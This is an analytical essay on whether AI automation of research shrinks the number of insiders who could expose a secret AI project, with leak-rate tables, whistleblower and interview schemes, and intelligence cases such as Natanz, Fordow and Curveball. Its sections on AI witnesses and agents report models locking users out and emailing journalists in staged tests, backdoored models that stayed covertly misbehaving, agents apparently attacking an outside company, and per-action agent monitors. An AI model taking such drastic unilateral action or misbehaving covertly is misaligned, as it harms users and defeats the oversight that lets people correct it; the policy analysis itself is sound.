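Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic measured this on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person does. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, and more than 90% of the work was at that level or higher.

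None of the work was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level at which an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use with nobody involved. For secrecy, the step from AL4 to AL5 matters more than the 26%. A task at AL4 still has a human supervisor, who may well know what it is for, so the number of insiders falls only if each supervisor can handle many more tasks.

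These are Anthropic's own figures, but outsiders have partly checked them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

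The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. A 12-fold gain would let 25 people do the work of 300, but the company's models improved only about twice as fast. Either the employees overestimated the effect or something else, such as a shortage of chips or of time to review results, held the research back. Their estimate is therefore a poor guide to how many fewer people a project would need. The model is also unreleased, so a project outside Anthropic would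 have to use a weaker one unless it had a comparable model of its own.

AI systems are much better at carrying out research than at choosing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but finds large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

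OpenAI gives a similar account in *Research acceleration* (2026), where it announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

As long as AI is better at running experiments than at choosing them, a project could replace the researchers who write its code sooner than those who decide what the code is for. The researchers who make those decisions know more of the secret, so automation would remove the less informed researchers first.

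### Why growing companies do not settle the question

Staff numbers seem to contradict the idea that AI is replacing researchers. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, and OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff in 2026.

Much of this growth may come from serving customers, which a secret project would not do. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, so revenue grew much faster than the workforce. The company could have hired thousands of people without adding many to the teams that train models.

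A study of Anthropic's workforce, by two of the company's economists and two outside researchers, is more useful because it looks at technical staff separately. NDTV reports that the number of technical hires still grew, though the junior share fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025. In an April survey, about a third of managers of machine-learning teams said they were hiring less because of AI.

We can't tell how many people a secret project would need even from technical hiring. When each researcher achieves more, a company in a race has good reason to hire more of them, because it wants the fastest progress it can afford, but a project with a fixed goal could hire fewer. A better test would be to compare how many people trained successive models of similar ambition.

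### The two-year example with fewer researchers

The earlier example had 10,000 insiders, of whom 1,000 were knowing insiders, and a project that had to stay secret for two years. At Grimes's high rate of 245 exposures per million person-years, the knowing insiders had a 39% chance of exposing it. Suppose automation cuts their number to 100:

100 × 2 × 0.000245 = 0.049

1 − exp(−0.049) ≈ 5%

The table varies the leak rate and the length of the project. The last two rows add the 9,000 other insiders.

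| Insiders | Leak rate per million person-years | Exposed within two years | Exposed within one year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 knowing | 245 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 knowing | 245 | 5% | 2% |
| 100 knowing, each five times as likely to talk | 1,225 | 22% | 12% |
| 100 knowing and 9,000 others | 245 for everyone | 99% | 89% |
| 100 knowing and 9,000 others | 245 for the 100, about 4 for the others | 12% | 6% |

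If the 9,000 others leak at the same rate as the researchers, removing 900 researchers leaves the two-year risk at 99%. But builders and suppliers usually have much less to reveal. If the others leak at Grimes's low rate of about four per million, automation lowers the two-year risk from 43% to 12%. The 9,000 then account for about 60% of the remaining risk, so replacing more researchers would achieve little.

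The five-fold increase in the third row is an assumption. The benefit would disappear only if the remaining people were ten times as likely to talk. If the leader instead managed to choose people who were a fifth as likely to talk, the risk from the 100 would be 1%.

All of this assumes that the 900 missing researchers never learn the secret. If they start on the project and AI replaces them a year later, they still know what they worked on. If they are as likely to talk after leaving as before, the chance of exposure is still 39%. Automating the research halfway through a project therefore protects the secret much less than automating it from the start.

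A shorter project is also less likely to be exposed, but AI may not speed up every stage. The lean AI project spends nine months preparing and nine months training its model. If AI halved the preparation time but didn't shorten training, the project would last 13.5 months instead of 18. The middle project would be no shorter as long as its builders still needed 15 months to finish the site. Its leaders might also use faster research to build a more capable model in the same time.

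If AI took over 90% of the researchers' work in the middle project, 30 researchers, 30 leaders and 50 people who design and run the computing cluster would remain. The number of knowing insiders would fall by 71%, from 380 to 110, but total headcount would fall by only 8%, from 3,280 to 3,010. For a state-run project, the chance of public exposure would fall from the 11% to just over 60% suggested above to 3–25%. At the Los Alamos rate of spying, the chance of having a spy would fall from 20–50% to 6–18%.

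### The people who would remain

An automated project would still need construction workers, technicians and suppliers, and might need more of them. Replacing people with AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor) increases the computing power a project needs for research, because agents run on chips. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Scher also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need large experiments to find the ones worth keeping. It is not publicly known how much a shortage of chips holds back frontier research. If that shortage is the main limit, a project with few researchers might still have to build the larger data centre, with 8,000 construction workers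 instead of 2,000.

After automation, most of the insiders who know the secret would no longer be researchers. In the automated version of the middle project, 80 of the 110 are leaders or cluster staff. People who run computer systems can often open files far outside their own work, as Snowden could, and the project would still need them until AI systems could run the cluster unaided.

The researchers who stay would probably each know more. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that managers at Anthropic now make twice as many code changes as before. The share of employees' interactive AI sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the next spring. Someone who supervises agents working on the data, the training code and the tests sees work that used to be compartmentalized among several people.

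A project could instead give each agent only the files for its task. But somebody has to combine the results, and one person can oversee only so much. Business Today reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. A project with too few supervisors would have to leave agents idle or supervise them less.

Automated research also produces a detailed written record, because agents leave transcripts of decisions that human researchers often make in conversation. Raj reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. A secret project that kept similar records would have an archive documenting its purpose and methods. An insider who copied part of it could give a reporter or a rival much better evidence than a personal account.

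A project could vet 100 people more carefully than 1,000 and pay them better, which would help with some of these problems. It could also choose senior people with long records of loyalty, but senior people can defect too. Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, and Alibek, the organisation's deputy director, both did. Senior people also know enough that a single defection can reveal almost everything.

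Oversight may bring in more people. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. A secret project would have no such public commitment, but a government worried about losing control of its AI systems might want independent experts to check them. Like the Justice Department lawyers in Pozen's example, these experts would be more likely than the project's own staff to take an objection outside the project.

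### AI systems as witnesses

The AI systems that replaced researchers would have access to much of the same information, and some might report it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on its tests of the model, describes simulations in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When testers gave it access to a computer and told it to act boldly, it often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of their systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement.

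*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) found that rates of this behaviour differed widely between families of models. Telling an agent to act morally made reports more common, and giving it a more complicated task made them rarer. In tests with its auditing tool Petri the same year, Anthropic found that models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless things, such as a company putting sugar in sweets.

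These were staged scenarios with invented companies, so they can't supply a leak rate. A secret project could also train its model never to report anything, or cut it off from outside networks. Baker and colleagues suggest that an international agreement could require developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could remove or skip this training, but Baker and colleagues point out that doing so would take people, who could talk themselves. That may be little protection if the team is small and loyal.

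Even if an AI system's report got out, it might not expose the project, because the people who received it would have to believe it. An official might well dismiss an unexpected message from an AI system as an error, especially if such systems were known for false alarms. Copies of internal documents would make the message more credible, since a person could check them.

AI systems also break the formula's assumption that insiders act independently, because copies of one model share the same training. They might all keep the secret, or any of them might reveal it in the same situation. If 30,000 people each had the high leak rate, they would almost certainly expose a project within a year, but the same doesn't follow for 30,000 copies of one model, about as many agents as Anthropic runs at a time. An analyst could instead estimate the chance that the model has a tendency to reveal the secret,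 and add it to the chance of a leak by the people who know. If the model's chance is 2% and that of the 100 knowing insiders is 5%, the total is about 7%, however many copies are running.

Shared training could help a spy in the same way. *I'm Sorry Dave* extends the idea of an insider threat to AI systems that misuse their access, including systems that a hostile state has manipulated. An AI system lacks one common human motive, a grudge against a manager. But the paper cites experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave covertly, and further training failed to remove the behaviour completely. A rival that tampered with a project's model could turn every copy into a spy. There is no public evidence that this has happened at an AI company.

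### Agents that act outside the project

An AI agent can also expose a project by doing something that outsiders notice. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after the discovery.

Earlier secret programmes had a similar problem when aircraft crashed, because outsiders saw the event and then looked for its cause. An AI company may still hide the purpose of its work after such an incident, because people already know that it develops AI. A government would find it much harder to explain why its agents had attacked a foreign company from a supposed weather service.

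A project can monitor its agents and restrict what they can reach. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. Many of these may have been harmless or invisible from outside, so the total isn't a count of near-exposures. But with a billion decisions a month, even a very rare kind of mistake would happen repeatedly unless something stopped it.

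Disconnecting the data centre from the internet would remove most of this danger. It would also cut the agents off from outside software and information, which could slow the research and prolong the project. Whether to disconnect depends on which risk is greater, and in a project with 100 knowing insiders and thousands of poorly controlled agents, the agents may be the greater risk.

### AI that watches the staff

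AI could also lower the leak rate among the people who remain. Scher notes that companies and classified programmes already use software to log activity on work devices and guard against the loss of sensitive data. AI systems could search far more of the data this software collects for suspicious patterns than a human security team could. OpenAI's use of ChatGPT to look for the source of a leak, described above, is an early example.

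If surveillance halved the high leak rate, the 1,000 knowing insiders would have a 22% chance of exposing the project within two years instead of 39%. For 100 insiders, the chance would fall from 5% to about 2%. Nobody has measured whether AI surveillance has an effect of this size.

Surveillance of staff would probably work best against people like Linwei Ding, who copied files at work for almost a year. It would be less useful against someone who relied on memory, as ten of the spies in Herbig's study did. Heavy surveillance could also make staff resentful, and grievance is one of the reasons people spy.

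False alarms are another problem because spies are rare. Suppose one of the middle project's 380 knowing insiders is a spy, and the system wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones each year. Even if it caught the spy, it would also flag about 19 innocent people a year. Security officers would have to investigate all of them, and some of those investigated might leave or become less loyal.

With 110 insiders, the same system would wrongly flag only five or six, so a small team would be easier to watch. But each researcher would be harder to do without. Groves kept Oppenheimer for this reason, despite his security officers' doubts. The leader of a project with only 30 researchers might face the same decision about many of them.

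## Using insiders to find a secret project

A government or treaty body looking for a secret project would want to hear from the people who might expose it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to reach them: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. All three already exist for other purposes, so they could start sooner than most methods that monitor chips. It is unclear how well they would work, because a determined state might find enough loyal accomplices to defeat them.

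### Whistleblower programmes

A hotline is of little use to a researcher whose government has put a camera in their office and spyware on their laptop. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the inspected state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the state could not tell who had reported something.

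Some employees will not know that their work breaks an agreement. During a visit, they could read what the state has declared about their work, on a computer whose screen nobody else can see. An engineer who remembers a four-month training run might find that the state has declared it as weather simulation. The engineer could report this without revealing any code.

The scheme depends on the state sending the right people. Inspectors could check this by comparing the staff list with publications and social media, and by testing whether visitors know what their jobs require. But a state is unlikely to send anyone from a team whose existence it denies. Employees of chip makers and other suppliers may be more promising witnesses to a hidden data centre. The largest suppliers have too many employees for everyone to visit, but those the state isn't watching closely could report anonymously online.

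Scher also recommends anonymous channels, money and asylum. He models the payments on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could not copy this exactly, because a state caught running a secret project might refuse to pay a fine. The treaty's members would probably have to set up a reward fund in advance.

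Rewards can also attract invented stories. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that investigators confirm independently. This would discourage liars, but an honest witness might go unpaid if the state moved the equipment before inspectors arrived, as Iraq did in June 1991.

Scher would extend asylum to the whistleblower's family, which matters where the state can punish relatives, as in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. The family would still have to get out of the country.

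### Interviews with staff

An interviewee can expose a project without meaning to. If inspectors separately ask 20 engineers which chips they used in March and what for, invented answers may contradict each other. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

The inspected state has to make its staff available for interviews and let them speak freely. Both sides could agree on the questions beforehand to protect commercial secrets. Scher suggests a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but having an official from that country in the room could frighten the researcher into silence.

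Interviews fail if accomplices rehearse a consistent story, or if the people who know the secret never appear. Interviews are also less useful if the state knows what the inspectors have already found. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records to Evade Nuclear Probes* cites Middle Eastern intelligence officials who said confidential IAEA papers circulated among senior Iranian officials between 2004 and 2006. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, said Iran could have used the papers to prepare answers that admitted what the agency already knew.

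Better lie detectors might help. The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests for all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, cites an AI system that identified liars with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but Mulligan expects it to do worse elsewhere. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing such technology because governments could abuse it.

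### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies can recruit insiders, intercept messages and break into computers without the inspected state's permission. Scher adds that financial records might reveal chip rentals or unusual hiring. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national agencies, because states would take a new risk by authorising an international body to spy on them. Countries with weak agencies could rely on stronger ones. In an agreement between the United States and China, for example, a third country might trust each of them to watch the other.

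Good counterintelligence can defeat these methods. Even when an agency does find a secret project, other countries may not believe it, because the agency often cannot explain how it knows without endangering its source. It can also be hard to establish where such information came from, as the cases of two Iranian nuclear sites show.

On 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak (Gerami and Goldschmidt 2012, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*). American intelligence had probably found both sites first. *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis 2007) cites reports by the journalist Mark Hibbs that American intelligence had suspected the sites for about a year, based on satellite images and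 purchasing records, and that the United States had given the IAEA their coordinates some weeks before the announcement.

The exiles described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel, but it was for enriching uranium. An insider who understood the site would probably not have made that mistake. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) claims that someone leaked the American information to the group, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence supplied it. Nobody has proved either account, so Natanz is weak evidence that insiders expose secret sites.

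The second site, an enrichment plant at Fordow, has a much stronger link to an insider. The Irish Times' *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023) names the source as Alireza Akbari, a former Iranian deputy defence minister who spied for Britain. Three unnamed Western officials said a British intelligence officer passed Akbari's information on Fordow to Israel and other friendly agencies in 2008. Arab News writes that British officials have admitted his role, but according to The Irish Times, Britain has never publicly acknowledged him.

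Iran told the IAEA about Fordow on 21 September 2009, four days before President Obama announced it publicly. American officials said Iran knew they had found the site, but Common Dreams (2009) argues that the officials did not know why Iran disclosed it. Either way, Western agencies had apparently known about Fordow for at least several months before the public did.

Asylum cannot protect a source who returns home. Akbari moved to Britain after a brief detention in 2008 and later became a British citizen. Iran reportedly arrested him when he went back in 2019. *Britain Condemns Iran's Execution Of British-Iranian National As 'Barbaric'* reports that the Iranian judiciary announced his hanging in January 2023 and critics called the sentence political.

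### Insiders nobody heard, and one who lied

Some of the Iraqi officials who defected after the 1991 defeat might have talked earlier if the IAEA inspectors already visiting Tuwaitha had offered them a safe way to do it. Somebody did talk about Dimona, but American officials did not believe the reports of a reprocessing plant.

American analysts missed so much in Iraq before 1991, and a decade later they made the opposite mistake. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi who arrived at a German refugee centre in 1999, claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. German intelligence questioned him and passed his account to the Americans, who codenamed him "Curveball". Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's intelligence agency circulated almost 100 reports based on what he said. It did not check whether he was reliable, because it thought that was the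 analysts' job.

The analysts believed him largely because his descriptions were detailed and technically plausible. When satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used, the analysts suggested that Iraq might have put it up temporarily to fool the satellites. When years of searches found nothing, they concluded that the laboratories were well hidden.

Three other informants seemed to support Curveball's story, but American intelligence had already judged one of them a fabricator and failed to withdraw his report, and another later recanted. Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, a senior German intelligence officer said his agency had always told the Americans the account "was not proven". Powell said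 the CIA's director had assured him it was solid.

The CIA withdrew the reports in May 2004. Curveball later admitted in a *Guardian* interview that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein, according to Common Dreams (2011).

The CIA believed Curveball, an informant who was lying, and ignored employees who doubted him. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes two analysts who lost their posts for "causing waves" after they questioned his reliability.

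### How a tip becomes a finding

A hypothetical calculation shows how much a tip should change an agency's mind. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a particular state has a secret AI project. If it does, there is a 20% chance that someone reports it in a given year. If it does not, there is still a 2% chance of a false report. After one tip, the chance that the project exists is:

(0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.02) ≈ 17%

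A second, independent tip raises the chance to 67%, and a third raises it to 95%. But if the second informant is only repeating what the first one said, the chance stays at 17%. Multiple reports from one informant, such as Curveball's 100, also don't count as independent tips.

The calculation also shows that rewards could make each tip less reliable. If they doubled the chance of a true report to 40% but quadrupled the chance of a false one to 8%, a single tip would mean only a 9% chance that the project existed. Rewards therefore make more sense if the agency has enough investigators to check the extra reports.

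It can be hard to tell whether sources are independent. In 2008 the IAEA said it took some documents about Iranian weapons work seriously, partly because several states had supplied the information and it seemed to come from multiple sources over different periods. The journalist Gareth Porter, who quotes this assessment, argues that the documents were fraudulent. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head at the time, wrote in his memoirs that "No one knew if any of this was real". According to Common Dreams (2014), he also doubted a document that Israel supplied in 2009, because it had no identifiable source, official markings or record of who had handled it.

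An agency can avoid some of these arguments by using a tip only to decide where to look. Inspectors who visit a suspected data centre can measure its power supply and count its chips, so other countries do not have to trust the original source. This works best when the informant names a fixed place. Curveball described mobile laboratories, so an empty site did not disprove his story. A tip about the secret use of a known data centre is harder to check than one about a hidden building, because the chips may look the same whatever they are computing.

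If the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking the state for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts. Inspectors could then investigate the suspicious site or staff more closely than would be practical everywhere. The chemical weapons treaty goes further and allows inspections of any site at short notice, with no right of refusal. No country has used this power, so nobody knows whether a state with something to hide would let inspectors in.

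### Small sites and small teams

Human sources would be most useful for finding data centres that satellites miss. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. But smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces in permits and sales records, so a tip is also less likely.

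Dividing a large project between small sites does not have this advantage, because it takes more guards and technicians in total. A project is harder to find through insiders if it needs only a few people and the state can vet and watch them all. The table shows how often each insider who knows of a two-year project would have to report it for inspectors to have an even chance of hearing about it.

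| Knowing insiders | Reports needed per million person-years |
|---|---:|
| 380 (the middle AI project) | 910 |
| 110 (the same project with automated research) | 3,150 |
| 20 (a very small team) | 17,300 |

Unnamed insiders at OpenAI were the source of about 1,300 news stories per million person-years. If staff on a secret project reported it that often, inspectors would probably hear about the middle project but not the automated one. A whistleblower programme for the automated project would have to make people more than twice as willing to talk as OpenAI's staff were, despite much greater risks. Suppliers could still reveal the smaller projects, but only if the chip orders looked suspicious.

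### Whether AI makes human sources more important

Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, argues that AI will make human intelligence more important. He expects AI to make satellite images and other technical intelligence cheap enough for every government to afford, so good human sources will give an agency an advantage its rivals cannot easily copy. Human sources could also help agencies recognise fakes. If a state used AI to generate ten false phone calls for every real one, an insider might know which were real. If AI makes electronic messages untrustworthy, people can still meet in person, as they would in Baker and colleagues' whistleblower programme.

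Mulligan also thinks many AI researchers have doubts about their work that an intelligence officer could use to recruit them. Some might respond to an appeal to beat China, others to a promise that the United States would develop AI more carefully.

His article also contains good reasons for doubt. AI can help a fabricator invent a consistent story and forge supporting documents. Curveball persuaded analysts with technical detail, which a language model can supply in any amount. AI also makes surveillance cheaper. Mulligan points out that a security service can't investigate everyone who drops a paper cup in case it contains a hidden message, but it can investigate every cup that a known suspect drops. The state would know the few staff of a secret AI project and could treat them all as suspects.

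Mulligan accepts that human intelligence becomes less valuable overall as fewer people have access to secrets, but says that each remaining source could be worth more. That is a good reason for an agency to invest in sources, but it does not make the agency more likely to have one in a particular project. A treaty body needs to estimate that likelihood to judge whether it would detect a violation.

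### The choices an agency faces

An agency can set up a whistleblower programme and wait for volunteers, or it can try to recruit spies. A whistleblower programme is cheaper and less hostile, and a state that has signed a treaty may accept it. Recruitment is the better option if the state blocks contact with its staff, but a state that catches a spy may use the affair as an excuse to stop cooperating.

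The agency must also decide how much evidence it needs before it acts. Waiting for a second source guards against another fabricator like Curveball, but a lean AI project might finish within 18 months. The agency can reasonably require less evidence for steps that do little harm if the tip is false. A 17% chance of a secret project could justify requesting an explanation or an inspection, but not sanctions or an attack.

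Finally, the agency has to decide whom to tell. Publishing the information puts pressure on the state and may encourage other witnesses to come forward, but it prompts the state to search for the source. Keeping it secret protects the source and lets the agency learn more, but the project continues in the meantime. The agency could instead give inspectors the location and let them find their own evidence, as the United States reportedly did with Natanz. This lowers the risk to the source but does not remove it, because the state will have a short list of suspects if only a few people knew about the site.
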